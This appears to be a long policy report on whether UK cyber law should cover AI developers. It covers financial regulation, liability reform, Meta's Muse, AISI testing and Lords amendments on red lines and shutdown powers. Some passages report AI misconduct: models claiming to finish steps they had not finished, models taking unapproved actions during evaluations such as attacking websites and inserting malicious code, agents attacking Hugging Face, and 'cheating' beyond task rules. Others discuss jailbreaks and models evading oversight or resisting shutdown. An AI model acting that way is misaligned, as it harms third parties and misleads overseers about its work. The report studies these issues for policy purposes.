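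Under those rules, the supplier must report serious incidents and test how well it would cope with severe disruption. The regulators cannot fine it, but they can censure it publicly and, in the worst case, restrict or ban its services to financial firms. For a company that sells to most of the City of London, a ban would probably cost more than a fine.

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury then added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 17 November 2026). The second group shows that the regime covers more than cloud computing. BlackRock supplies financial institutions with an investment management platform, and Form3 works in payments (The Paypers,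 *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*).

None of the nine is listed as a developer of AI models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do train models, but Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* points out that the regulations name the subsidiaries that serve customers in the region, not their American parents. Oversight also covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). If several banks used an AI model through Amazon's cloud, the regulators could ask whether the cloud service would survive a failure, but they would have much less reason to ask how the developer had trained the model.

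The Treasury could designate an AI developer without a new Act. The law doesn't limit how many designations it can make, although it expects to make few. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended that it designate AI and cloud providers critical to the financial sector. After the July announcement, they added that the government may need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The argument for designating a developer would be strong if most high-street banks came to rely on its model to check payments for fraud, so that an outage would stop people from paying their bills.

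Designation would then require the developer to report incidents and do some testing. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that oversight extends only to the resilience of services to UK financial firms. The developer would have to show that its fraud checks would keep working, but the regime would not cover its model's ability to plan a cyberattack on a hospital. The first designations also came three years after the 2023 Act, so critical suppliers under the Cyber Bill may not be designated quickly either.

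The regulators are also putting more pressure on financial firms themselves. In October 2026, the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, 52 per cent above the previous 18-month peak. SCL reports that the three regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance about preparing for cyber incidents, and have published examples of good practice on AI-related threats. A bank might respond by demanding more information from its AI supplier, but the supplier would have to provide it only if their contract required it.

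### The voluntary code on AI security

The government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, was written specifically for AI, but it is not legally binding. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the code has 13 principles, including that companies should design AI systems "for security as well as functionality and performance". Under the code, developers should identify and protect their assets, including models, and test them for security before release, preferably with the help of independent testers. They should also keep monitoring how systems behave after release.

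If these principles were law, they would cover most of what a duty to protect model weights would require and part of what a duty to allow outside testing would require. The testing would still be narrower than AISI's, because security testers look mainly for ways to attack or manipulate a system, while AISI also examines what the system could do to other people.

ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in 2025, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but auditors can check whether a supplier meets it, and customers can require it in contracts. If a water company required its AI supplier to meet the standard and the supplier did not, the company could sue for breach of contract or switch suppliers. The public would have no claim under that contract, and no regulator could fine the supplier for failing to meet the standard.

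Ministers could give the code more force by using it as the starting point for a code of practice under Part 3 of the Cyber Bill, which regulators could consult when deciding whether an operator had taken appropriate security measures. A judge in a negligence case could also treat the code as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. According to The Legal 500, international standards bodies added ISO/IEC 27090, which covers threats including the theft of models, in October 2026. Ministers who wanted to regulate the security of frontier models would therefore not have to write the technical requirements from scratch.

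### Liability for software and AI

Compensation is the only missing duty with a detailed reform proposal. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Commission proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however companies supply them, which would settle whether software that people download or use online counts as a product. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, according to The Legal 500.

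Suppose a diabetic patient at home takes the wrong dose of insulin on an AI app's advice and ends up in hospital. At present, the patient may have to prove that the app's company was negligent. Under the proposal, they would instead have to prove that the app was defective, meaning less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury, however careful the company had been. If the fault lay in another company's model that the app was built on, the patient might also be able to sue the model's developer, because the 1987 Act covers the makers of components.

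Two other parts of the proposal address problems that are particularly serious for AI. The Commission wants to clarify who is liable when a defect arises after supply, for example because an update made a safe app dangerous. It would also let a court presume that a product was defective when this is exceptionally difficult to prove, unless the company proved otherwise. This presumption would be combined with a mechanism for sharing the risk. It would help the patient if only the developer had the records needed to explain the recommendation.

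If an AI agent wrecked a company's servers, the reform would help the company only if it also extended the 1987 Act to business property. The Act also gives producers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed them to discover the defect. Frontier developers often say that they cannot fully predict what their models will do, and they would very likely argue this in court. The Commission can only recommend a change, so the reform cannot help claimants until Parliament legislates.

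This is how the candidates compared in early December 2026:

| Law or proposal | Whom it binds | Trigger | Heaviest sanction | Missing duties it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Everyone | Access or acts that a person knows to be unauthorised | Life in prison, for the gravest damage | None directly |
| Data protection law | Controllers and processors | Use of personal data | £17.5 million or 4 per cent of turnover | Parts of five: risk assessment, weights, incidents, stop orders and compensation |
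| Product security law | Makers and sellers of consumer connectable products | Supplying a product in the UK | £10 million or 4 per cent of revenue | Stop orders, for devices only |
| Critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Risk to the financial system | A ban on serving financial firms | Incident reporting and some testing, for finance only |
| AI security code and ETSI standard | Nobody | A company chooses to follow them | None | Weights and security testing, if ministers made them binding |
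| Law Commission proposal | Producers of software and AI | A defect that causes injury or damages private property | Damages | Compensation, if Parliament enacts it |

### How regulators handled Meta's Muse

The launch of Meta's AI agent Muse in November 2026 shows how regulators use existing law when a new kind of AI product arrives. Muse can shop, book travel and send emails, and is available as a separate app and inside WhatsApp. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Currys and easyJet agreed to make their apps or websites easier for the agent to use. According to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, Meta says that Muse cannot buy anything or send an email without the user's approval, and that a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the user's permissions.

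An agent like this falls under several laws at once. The Competition and Markets Authority, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom cooperate on such problems through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which published a paper on AI agents in March 2026. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes how agents trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law while exposing gaps between these laws. The regulators then sent ministers a joint letter on 16 November. According to The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect companies to contact them early, meet the relevant legal requirements before launching an agent, and check each later change to the product against those requirements.

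The last of these matters because an update can move an agent into a regulated activity. An assistant that explains a household's spending may not need FCA permission. If Meta later let it recommend loans and help with the applications, Meta might be credit broking and need authorisation. In a statement on 24 November, the day of the launch, the FCA said whether authorisation is needed depends on what the agent does.

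By then, the Competition and Markets Authority had persuaded Meta to make its terms and conditions fairer. The authority's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said it would now "examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice", according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Meta had good reason to cooperate, because since 2025 the authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of global turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court. Meta also agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO will monitor the product and receive reports on it.

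The FCA was less successful. It offered to test Muse with Meta in its own test environment before the launch, to see how the agent dealt with ordinary consumers, but Meta declined. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare, and Meta had told the regulator about its plans only the month before, according to Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, a Swedish report that cites Wired. Meta says its discussions with regulators have been constructive. Reuters had reported the week before the launch that Muse sent one message containing random bank account balances, a fault that a financial regulator might want to investigate before the public gets the product. Most of the problems Reuters described apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

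The regulators obtained a lot from Meta without an AI Act, some of it before the launch. They were most effective where an existing law already set out Meta's duties and carried a heavy fine. Testing before release is one of the duties that UK law lacks, so Meta could refuse to do it. The regulators also treated Muse as a consumer product, and their public statements did not address the dangers of the underlying model, Muse Spark. Two days before the launch, Meta's chief AI officer had warned on social media that humanity could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. None of the four regulators is responsible for finding out what Meta is doing to prevent that.

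## The case for keeping AI developers outside the cyber rules

Ministers could have used the Cyber Bill to make a regulator responsible for the dangers of models such as Muse Spark, but they chose not to. Baroness Lloyd of Effra defended that decision in the Lords Grand Committee, which began on 1 September 2026. She argued that rules on developers would not stop hostile people from using AI, that the Bill protects critical organisations whatever technology threatens them, and that AISI already tests models before release. Some of the government's critics also want to keep developers out of the Bill, but because they distrust ministers and think the government is taking wide powers over foreign companies whose models Britain needs.

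### Defending the target

Suppose a criminal gang wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. Parliament could require OpenAI and Anthropic to watch their customers more closely, but the gang could then download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no developer can see how the model is used. A legal duty on the hospital to secure its systems helps whichever model the gang uses.

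A duty of this kind also applies before anyone knows what caused an attack. If attackers like those who hit the Department for Work and Pensions in November seriously disrupted a hospital, the hospital would have to report the disruption whether or not the attackers had used AI. Parliament would also not have to rewrite the duty when attackers moved to another technology.

Ministers defend sector regulation of AI in much the same way. In a Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer asked how well cybersecurity law dealt with AI threats, and Lloyd (2026) pointed to the rules that already applied to AI systems.

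Lloyd's argument is weaker where it assumes that developers can do little about hostile users. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models to approved partners. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* explains that it also set up Project Glasswing to give some of the world's largest technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws that Mythos can find. These precautions make sense only if they keep the model away from some attackers for a time. A legal duty could not keep it from them forever, but a hospital would be safer with three more months to repair its systems.

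The Bill also leaves most targets unprotected. In an open letter on 15 April, Liz Kendall, by then business secretary, warned that criminals would attack "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector". Attackers shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the carmaker and its suppliers going, as Miller recounts. Neither the NIS Regulations nor the Bill covers car manufacturing. And OpenAI itself, rather than a hostile user, was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

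### What AISI tests and what it has found

The government's argument therefore relies heavily on AISI, because it is the only part of the state that routinely examines frontier models themselves. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. Under voluntary agreements, developers give it access to models before deployment, and its staff assess what the models can do and what risks they create.

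AISI's first published results, from May 2024, show how this works. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that AISI tested five publicly available large language models in four areas: cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomy, and the strength of the developers' safeguards. Testers asked the models scientific questions and compared their answers with those of PhD-level experts. They also gave the models hacking challenges and tasks to carry out as agents, such as running code or navigating a website. Finally, they tried to *jailbreak* the models, which means wording a request so that a model gives help it is supposed to refuse.

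Several models matched the experts in chemistry and biology, and the models could complete basic to intermediate hacking challenges. But they failed at longer tasks. They made sensible plans but did not correct early mistakes, and they often reported finishing steps they had not finished. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some produced harmful material even when nobody tried to get round the safeguards.

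Two years later the results were much more worrying. AISI found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", according to Kendall's letter. It also found that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months not long before. According to Reporter.gr, AISI announced in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code.

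Without AISI, ministers would have had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of Mythos. Kendall could instead give company boards an independent warning and tell them to start rehearsing for attacks. However, AISI can only report a danger, and a developer that disagrees can release the model anyway. The jailbreak results support Lloyd's doubt that developers can keep hostile users out, but they also count against her, because they show that developers in 2024 were releasing models with safeguards that simple tricks could defeat, and a rule might have discouraged this.

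Parliament cannot easily check AISI's work either. It should be easier for MPs to question the institute, because ministers cite it as a reason not to legislate. The business committee asked in July to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI. It waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told AISI's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

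### Access on American terms

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day Grand Committee began, without first letting AISI test it. Until then AISI had taken part in every pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

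Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. On 22 September, the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said the request was meant to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. However, ministers never publicly confirmed any wider loss of access.

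Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models again. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

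The disruption had lasted about six weeks, roughly a third of the time frontier capabilities were taking to double. It was also only partial, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. De Zoete argued that the institute could still examine enough models to see "industry-wide capability jumps". This defence is reasonable if companies' models advance at much the same rate, but less convincing if the model AISI misses has a fault the others lack.

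It is hard to judge how much access was restored. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not list all the models under evaluation. The one Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, but the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic.

All this weakens Lloyd's third reason for not imposing duties on developers, which was that AISI tests their models. Testing American models now seems to need the White House's agreement as well as the developer's, and the minister responsible for AI will not promise that either agreement will last.

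But the episode does not show that Parliament should have put developers under the cyber rules. A legal right to test models would help only if the company, not Washington, was the obstacle, and accounts differ on which it was for Mythos 5.1. Mint treats Anthropic's decision as compliance with the White House request. British officials who spoke to the Financial Times saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation.

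Ministers could also argue that a legal duty to cooperate would make developers less helpful. A company that cooperates by choice may send engineers to explain a strange result, or supply a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Under a legal duty, its lawyers might let it provide only what the statute required. Nobody can know how much help AISI would lose until Parliament imposes one, but the government has reason to be careful because it has little power over American companies.

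### The fear of overreach

The government's critics start from Britain's weak position in AI. Smith argues that the country has no general-purpose developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) Defenders need these models as much as anybody. In the week she wrote, researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use. If British rules made developers release their models later in the UK, British security teams would find such flaws later than everybody else, while criminals abroad would be unaffected.

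Smith believes the AI agent clause could have this effect, because it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. She overstates its reach, since the clause applies only to regulated persons. But a developer deciding whether to launch in Britain has to consider what regulators might do later. Ministers have yet to define an AI agent or set a critical supplier's duties, so a cautious company might delay its launch until they do.

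Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. Peers agreed to the clause only a week after the government tabled it. Ministers had already proposed 64 other late amendments, and Lord Holmes warned that these would create a parallel regime for high-risk vendors and could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing technology contracts, according to Mondaq.

The Lords committee that examines ministerial powers had also objected to part of the Bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* includes a proposal from Lord Clement-Jones, made in response, to remove a power in clause 37. The power would let the Secretary of State use regulations to change what the Act says about consultation and parliamentary scrutiny of a code of practice. A minister could therefore ask Parliament to approve less scrutiny, in regulations that Parliament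 could not amend. People who want strict rules for developers have as much reason as Smith to dislike this, because a later government could use such a power to weaken the rules.

### Does regulation delay models?

Smith's claim that regulation already delays British access is based on *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They identified the models that were released in the EU or the UK later than in the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each.

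| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

Seven per cent of 375 is about 26 releases in eight years. The percentage combines models that came late with models that never came, and counts a minor update the same as a major new model. The third row matters most for Smith's argument about defenders. Whenever a new model topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, people in Britain could use it as soon as Americans could. The rate of delay has also generally fallen over time.

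The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. They attributed nine to other factors, such as shortages of computing power or a product not being ready in the necessary languages. These judgements are based on public evidence, and a company whose product is late for several reasons may prefer to cite regulation. The study has not been formally peer reviewed.

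Its comparison of the EU with the UK is more informative. The two have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back fewer models from the UK than from the EU. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, both a law and uncertainty about it can delay a release, which supports Smith's concern about powers that ministers have not yet defined.

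The study offers much weaker support for her case on cybersecurity law. The researchers found that the main barrier was data protection, particularly the rules on training models with personal data, which the Cyber Bill does not cover. They found no strong evidence that any other regulation had caused delays. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, highlighted the same result. However, the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

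The NIS Regulations, however, took effect a month before the earliest release in the sample. Larger developers may therefore have had cyber duties in Britain as cloud providers throughout the study period, with no visible effect on their releases. This is only weak evidence that such duties are harmless, because the developers may have assumed the Regulations did not apply to them.

British users lost access to leading models in 2026 because of the American government. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became widely available again. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations approved by the federal government, according to Newsday. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's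 approach volatile. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think-tank RUSI, warned that a narrow group was increasingly deciding who may use these models, on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders cannot see. The release-delay study concludes that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

Smith could reply that Britain should be even more careful not to add its own obstacles. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September, and his administration might treat British duties on American developers as a reason to restrict access again. That risk is real, but it would arise under any British law that imposed such duties.

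### What industry has asked for

Industry bodies have mostly complained about uncertainty. In a February briefing on the Bill, techUK (2026), the trade association for technology companies, welcomed its aims but objected that it left "substantial detail" to secondary legislation and guidance, which would determine whether the rules were clear and proportionate. In evidence to MPs that month, techUK raised the same concern about how the Bill would define its scope and what regulators would expect. The same objection applies to the AI agent clause, which the government tabled eight months later.

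More detail in the Bill might not have satisfied all of techUK's members. When the government consulted on its code of practice for AI security, most members who contributed to techUK's (2024) response did not think the UK needed a new national code, although the code that followed was voluntary. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks was more positive about Narayan's plans in October. She praised their focus on detecting threats and reporting incidents, but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", Infosecurity Magazine reported.

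The CBI, which represents employers across the economy, did not object to the clause when it responded to the government's AI security plan that month. Jordan Cummins of the CBI said firms would adopt AI faster when they were confident it was safe and secure. The CBI's members include many companies that buy AI, and buyers can gain from rules that their suppliers would rather avoid. Industry therefore does not have a single view on whether developers should have duties.

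### Where the two arguments part

Lloyd and Smith both oppose new duties on AI developers, but Smith objects to a clause that Lloyd's government wrote. Ministers present the clause as another protection for hospitals and water companies. Smith thinks it could also bring the developers that supply them under the cyber rules, through the critical supplier test.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with Lloyd's own reasoning. If the Bill already protects critical organisations whatever technology threatens them, it should not need a clause about one technology. Ministers could answer that a general security duty requires a hospital to be careful, but investigators need specific powers to find out why an AI agent failed. This is a good answer, but it also supports covering developers, because they will often hold the records that explain the failure.

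Ministers could settle much of the dispute by stating in the regulations whether supplying a model can by itself make a company a critical supplier. If they ruled this out, Smith would have less to fear and Lloyd's position would be consistent, but investigators might be able to question everyone involved in a serious incident except the company that built the agent.

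## The case for putting AI developers under the cyber rules now

Investigators may be unable to question the company that built an AI agent. Parliament could address this by bringing that company under the Bill, and several peers tabled amendments in August 2026 that would have done so. The most active were Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative who was running TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015.

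Proponents argue that AI agents are already breaking into computers, that a computer security bill is before Parliament now, and that a separate AI Act is years away. Frontier models also suit such a bill because criminals can use them in attacks and can target the companies that run them.

The summer's incidents are good evidence that the danger is real. According to Mondaq, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The same commentary mentions an open letter in which 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI-orchestrated attacks would become more widespread within months. Developers that signed the letter can hardly call the danger speculative when Parliament proposes to regulate them.

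The general rise in cyberattacks is weaker evidence. Ian Murray, the minister who opened the first Commons debate on the Bill in January, said the National Cyber Security Centre had dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 in 2024, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Those figures do not show how many of the attacks used AI.

The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, told the Lords on 14 July that legislation in this field was "unlikely to come before Parliament every year", according to Westminster Brief. The Cyber Bill's history supports his point. The government announced it ten working days after taking office in July 2024 and was still trying to pass it more than 28 months later. If ministers announced an AI bill in late 2027 and it moved at the same speed, it would still not have passed by spring 2030. A short bill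 with government backing could move much faster, but ministers had shown little sign of wanting one.

Murray's reason for covering managed service providers is that breaking into one can give an attacker access to all its customers. The same reason applies to many AI developers. If a developer's agents hold login details for thousands of customers, an attacker who takes over the developer's systems may be able to reach them all. The agents may also harm those customers without any attacker being involved. Regulators can designate such a developer as a critical supplier, but designation imposes no security duties until ministers write them.

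### What critics said the Bill left out

PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, sent written evidence to the Commons committee in January, well before the summer's incidents. It objected that the Bill judges an incident by its effects, such as the number of users affected and the length of the disruption. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent fails in a way nobody has seen before, but staff fix it after it has affected only 20 patients. The hospital might not have to report the failure, even if 40 other hospitals run the same model.

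PauseAI UK proposed that regulated organisations, when deciding whether to report a failure, should consider whether it was new to their sector and involved machine learning, even if staff had prevented the harm. The national incident response team would then have to send technical details to AISI within 72 hours. A hospital cannot always know whether a failure is new, so PauseAI UK suggested that regulators keep a shared register of known failures and that organisations report when in doubt. This would have been a way to learn about AI near misses with little extra work.

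Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved the reporting amendment in almost the same words on 5 February, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records. MPs evidently did not adopt it, since Harding proposed a different paragraph (f) for the same place in the Bill in August.

Harding also proposed a broader duty to report near misses within 72 hours. It would have covered attempts that an organisation's defences stopped, and reporting one would not by itself have exposed the organisation to extra liability. But her clause also required reports of any "cyber threat", defined as any potential event that could harm a system. Read literally, that would require a hospital to report every phishing email. A clause limited to near misses would have been much easier to defend, and would have filled a gap left by the government's AI agent clause.

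Richard Holland, a security adviser to public bodies, also told MPs that the Bill did not explicitly address the risks from AI, but he opposed separate compliance rules for AI (*Written evidence submitted by Richard Holland*). He wanted organisations to rehearse AI-enabled attacks, watch their AI systems for abnormal behaviour and show that they could retrain or recover a damaged model. All these duties would fall on operators, so his evidence supports ministers' decision to focus on the organisations that need protection.

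By July, senior lawmakers were complaining that the Bill did not effectively incorporate AI, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Effingham said in the Lords that AI did not appear to feature in the legislation at all. The omission does little harm for operators, whose duties apply whatever technology an attacker uses, but it matters much more for developers because the general rules may not cover them.

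The minister answered in that debate that the Bill lets the government add sectors and requirements later. "We must not legislate as though today's threats will stand still," she said. Changing threats are a good reason to give ministers flexible powers, but those powers achieve nothing unless ministers use them. Sir Oliver Dowden, a former Conservative deputy prime minister, had made a similar point in January about leaving the public sector out of the Bill. He said other priorities tend to overtake cyber security, and that legal requirements "force Ministers to think about it".

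### Bringing AI products into scope

Kidron's amendments would together have covered AI companies based on size or risk. Her probing amendment, which Clement-Jones supported, would have added AI products to the list of digital services. If peers had passed it, larger companies selling access to models would clearly have owed security and reporting duties. A smaller company would have owed the same duties if AISI or the Information Commission decided that its service posed a risk out of proportion to its size. That was sensible, because a firm with 30 employees can release a dangerous model.

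Those duties would mainly have protected the developer's own systems. To deal with what a model can do to other people, Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding proposed a clause on *red lines*, capabilities that no AI product in scope could have. According to the UK Parliament list of 26 August, a developer would have had to show that its product could not do any of the following, among other things:

- evade human oversight or resist being shut down;
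- copy or improve itself, or acquire computing power, to an extent that endangers data;
- carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure by itself, or substantially speed them up;
- support the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for attacks on such infrastructure;
- deceive or manipulate populations at scale.

AISI would have had to assess and approve each product before anyone could offer it in the UK. Neither the EU nor California requires official approval before a developer releases a model.

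Duties about a model's behaviour are hard to fit into a law about computer systems, as the clause's wording shows. Amendments in the Lords have to be relevant to the bill, so the drafters tied most of the red lines to infrastructure or data security. Helping with a biological weapon would count only if it facilitated an attack on critical infrastructure, so a model that helped somebody plan to release a pathogen at a music festival might not have crossed a red line. The approach works better for hacking and loss of control, which concern computer systems anyway.

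Proving that a model *cannot* do something is also much harder than showing that it usually refuses. PauseAI UK quotes AISI as finding "universal jailbreaks for every system we've tested". If AISI had applied the red lines strictly, it might have been unable to approve any leading model. It could instead have asked for evidence that the risk was acceptably low, but most of the clause does not specify how certain the evidence must be.

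The red line on cyberattacks might also cover models used for defence, because a model that finds flaws for a hospital's security team can find the same flaws for an attacker and so "substantially accelerate" attacks. Kidron's clause made no exception for restricted releases, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos, so British defenders could have lost the models that would help them most.

### Statutory powers for AISI

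Lord Tarassenko took a gentler approach. His three amendments on AISI are numbered 12, 85 and 86, according to Mondaq. The one he had tabled by 26 August would have required digital providers that rely on an AI product, such as cloud companies, to follow guidance from AISI as well as the Information Commission when securing their systems. This would have given AISI a recognised place in the law, but would have bound AI developers only if they were digital providers themselves.

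Clement-Jones went much further, proposing to require the Secretary of State to ensure that AISI has the power to set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect the systems and their developers, and make a developer suspend a system that fails the standards. AISI could have used these powers when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. Ministers would have decided which models counted as frontier systems, for example by the computing power used to train them.

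This was the best designed of the amendments. It would have let developers release a model unless AISI found a problem, whereas the red lines would have kept every model off the market until AISI approved it. The amendment also covered what models can do, as well as how well developers secure their servers. Its definition did not limit inspections to models on sale, so AISI might have been able to examine one that a company was still using only internally. It could have added two of the duties missing from UK law, outside testing and stop orders, at least for risks to essential services.

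The weakness was that AISI could inspect a model only if it posed a material risk, but would often have to inspect the model to find that out. Before an inspection, it could look for evidence of risk in the developer's published assessment or in tests the developer had agreed to, so the most secretive company would be the hardest to inspect. Clement-Jones could have fixed this by letting AISI inspect any model that *may* pose such a risk, much as the AI agent clause later did for incidents.

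AISI's research on *cheating*, its term for a model going outside its task or breaking the task's rules, supports giving this job to specialists. According to Mondaq, the findings suggest that cheating may become more damaging and harder to detect as models become more capable. An inspector who normally checks water treatment works would be unlikely to notice it.

Lloyd answered that AISI already tests models by agreement. But voluntary testing had failed before the White House became involved in 2026. PauseAI UK cites a TIME report from August 2025 confirming that Google DeepMind had not given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A British legal duty might well have made a difference, because the company is based in London.

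### Shutting down a model in an emergency

Clement-Jones, Kidron and Harding were also behind the kill-switch proposal that the Cabinet Office rejected. Under their clause, regulations could have allowed the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. something had compromised the security or operation of one or more relevant network and information systems;
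2. an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise;
3. the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The regulations would have required developers and data centres to prepare for an order by installing any equipment they needed to carry it out, keeping a secure line of communication open to the minister and holding regular exercises. Failing to do so would have been an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. These preparations may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a company that has never practised shutting down its model may not manage it quickly in a crisis.

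The clause provided only that regulations *may* create the shutdown power, so ministers could have declined to make any even if peers had won a vote.

Whether a shutdown order would work depends on where the model runs. An agent built on a hosted model has to send a request to the developer's servers before each new step, so it would stop if the developer obeyed the order and cut off access. The order would not stop an open-weight or stolen model that a criminal runs on their own computers. The minister could order a British data centre that houses those computers to close, but the same building might hold hospital records and banking systems. If the computers were in another country, the minister could not close the data centre.

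The Bill did not specifically require operators that use AI systems to be able to disable them safely, or to have a fallback once they had done so. PauseAI UK considered this the most important weakness for MPs to examine. A water company that cannot run its pumps without a model has a strong reason to keep using the model after an attacker has compromised it. The exercises in the peers' clause covered developers and data centres but not the water company, so a workable scheme would have needed both the clause and requirements on operators.

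Meanwhile, the government was proposing its own powers, which could have a similar effect. Lloyd tabled *vendor-related directions*, which would let a minister order an organisation such as a hospital to stop using a supplier's product if using it posed a risk to national security. Because a direction would bind the hospital, it would work even if an American developer refused to cooperate, but it would not stop a model that was attacking the hospital from outside.

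Another of Lloyd's amendments would let ministers give national security directions to companies that the regime does not regulate, if an essential activity would be at risk of disruption without their goods or services. Ministers would first have to name the company, or its type, in regulations. In an urgent case, the regulations could take effect at once but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. A developer whose model many hospitals depended on might qualify, although the risk would still have to concern its network and information systems.

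On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government therefore did not object to every way of cutting off a model, but its own proposals had weaker safeguards. The peers' clause required a report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown and let the High Court cancel the minister's requirements or order compensation. For the government's vendor-related directions, ministers could leave sensitive details out of the public notice and forbid the recipient to disclose the direction, and an annual report would mainly give numbers.

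### One regulator or twelve

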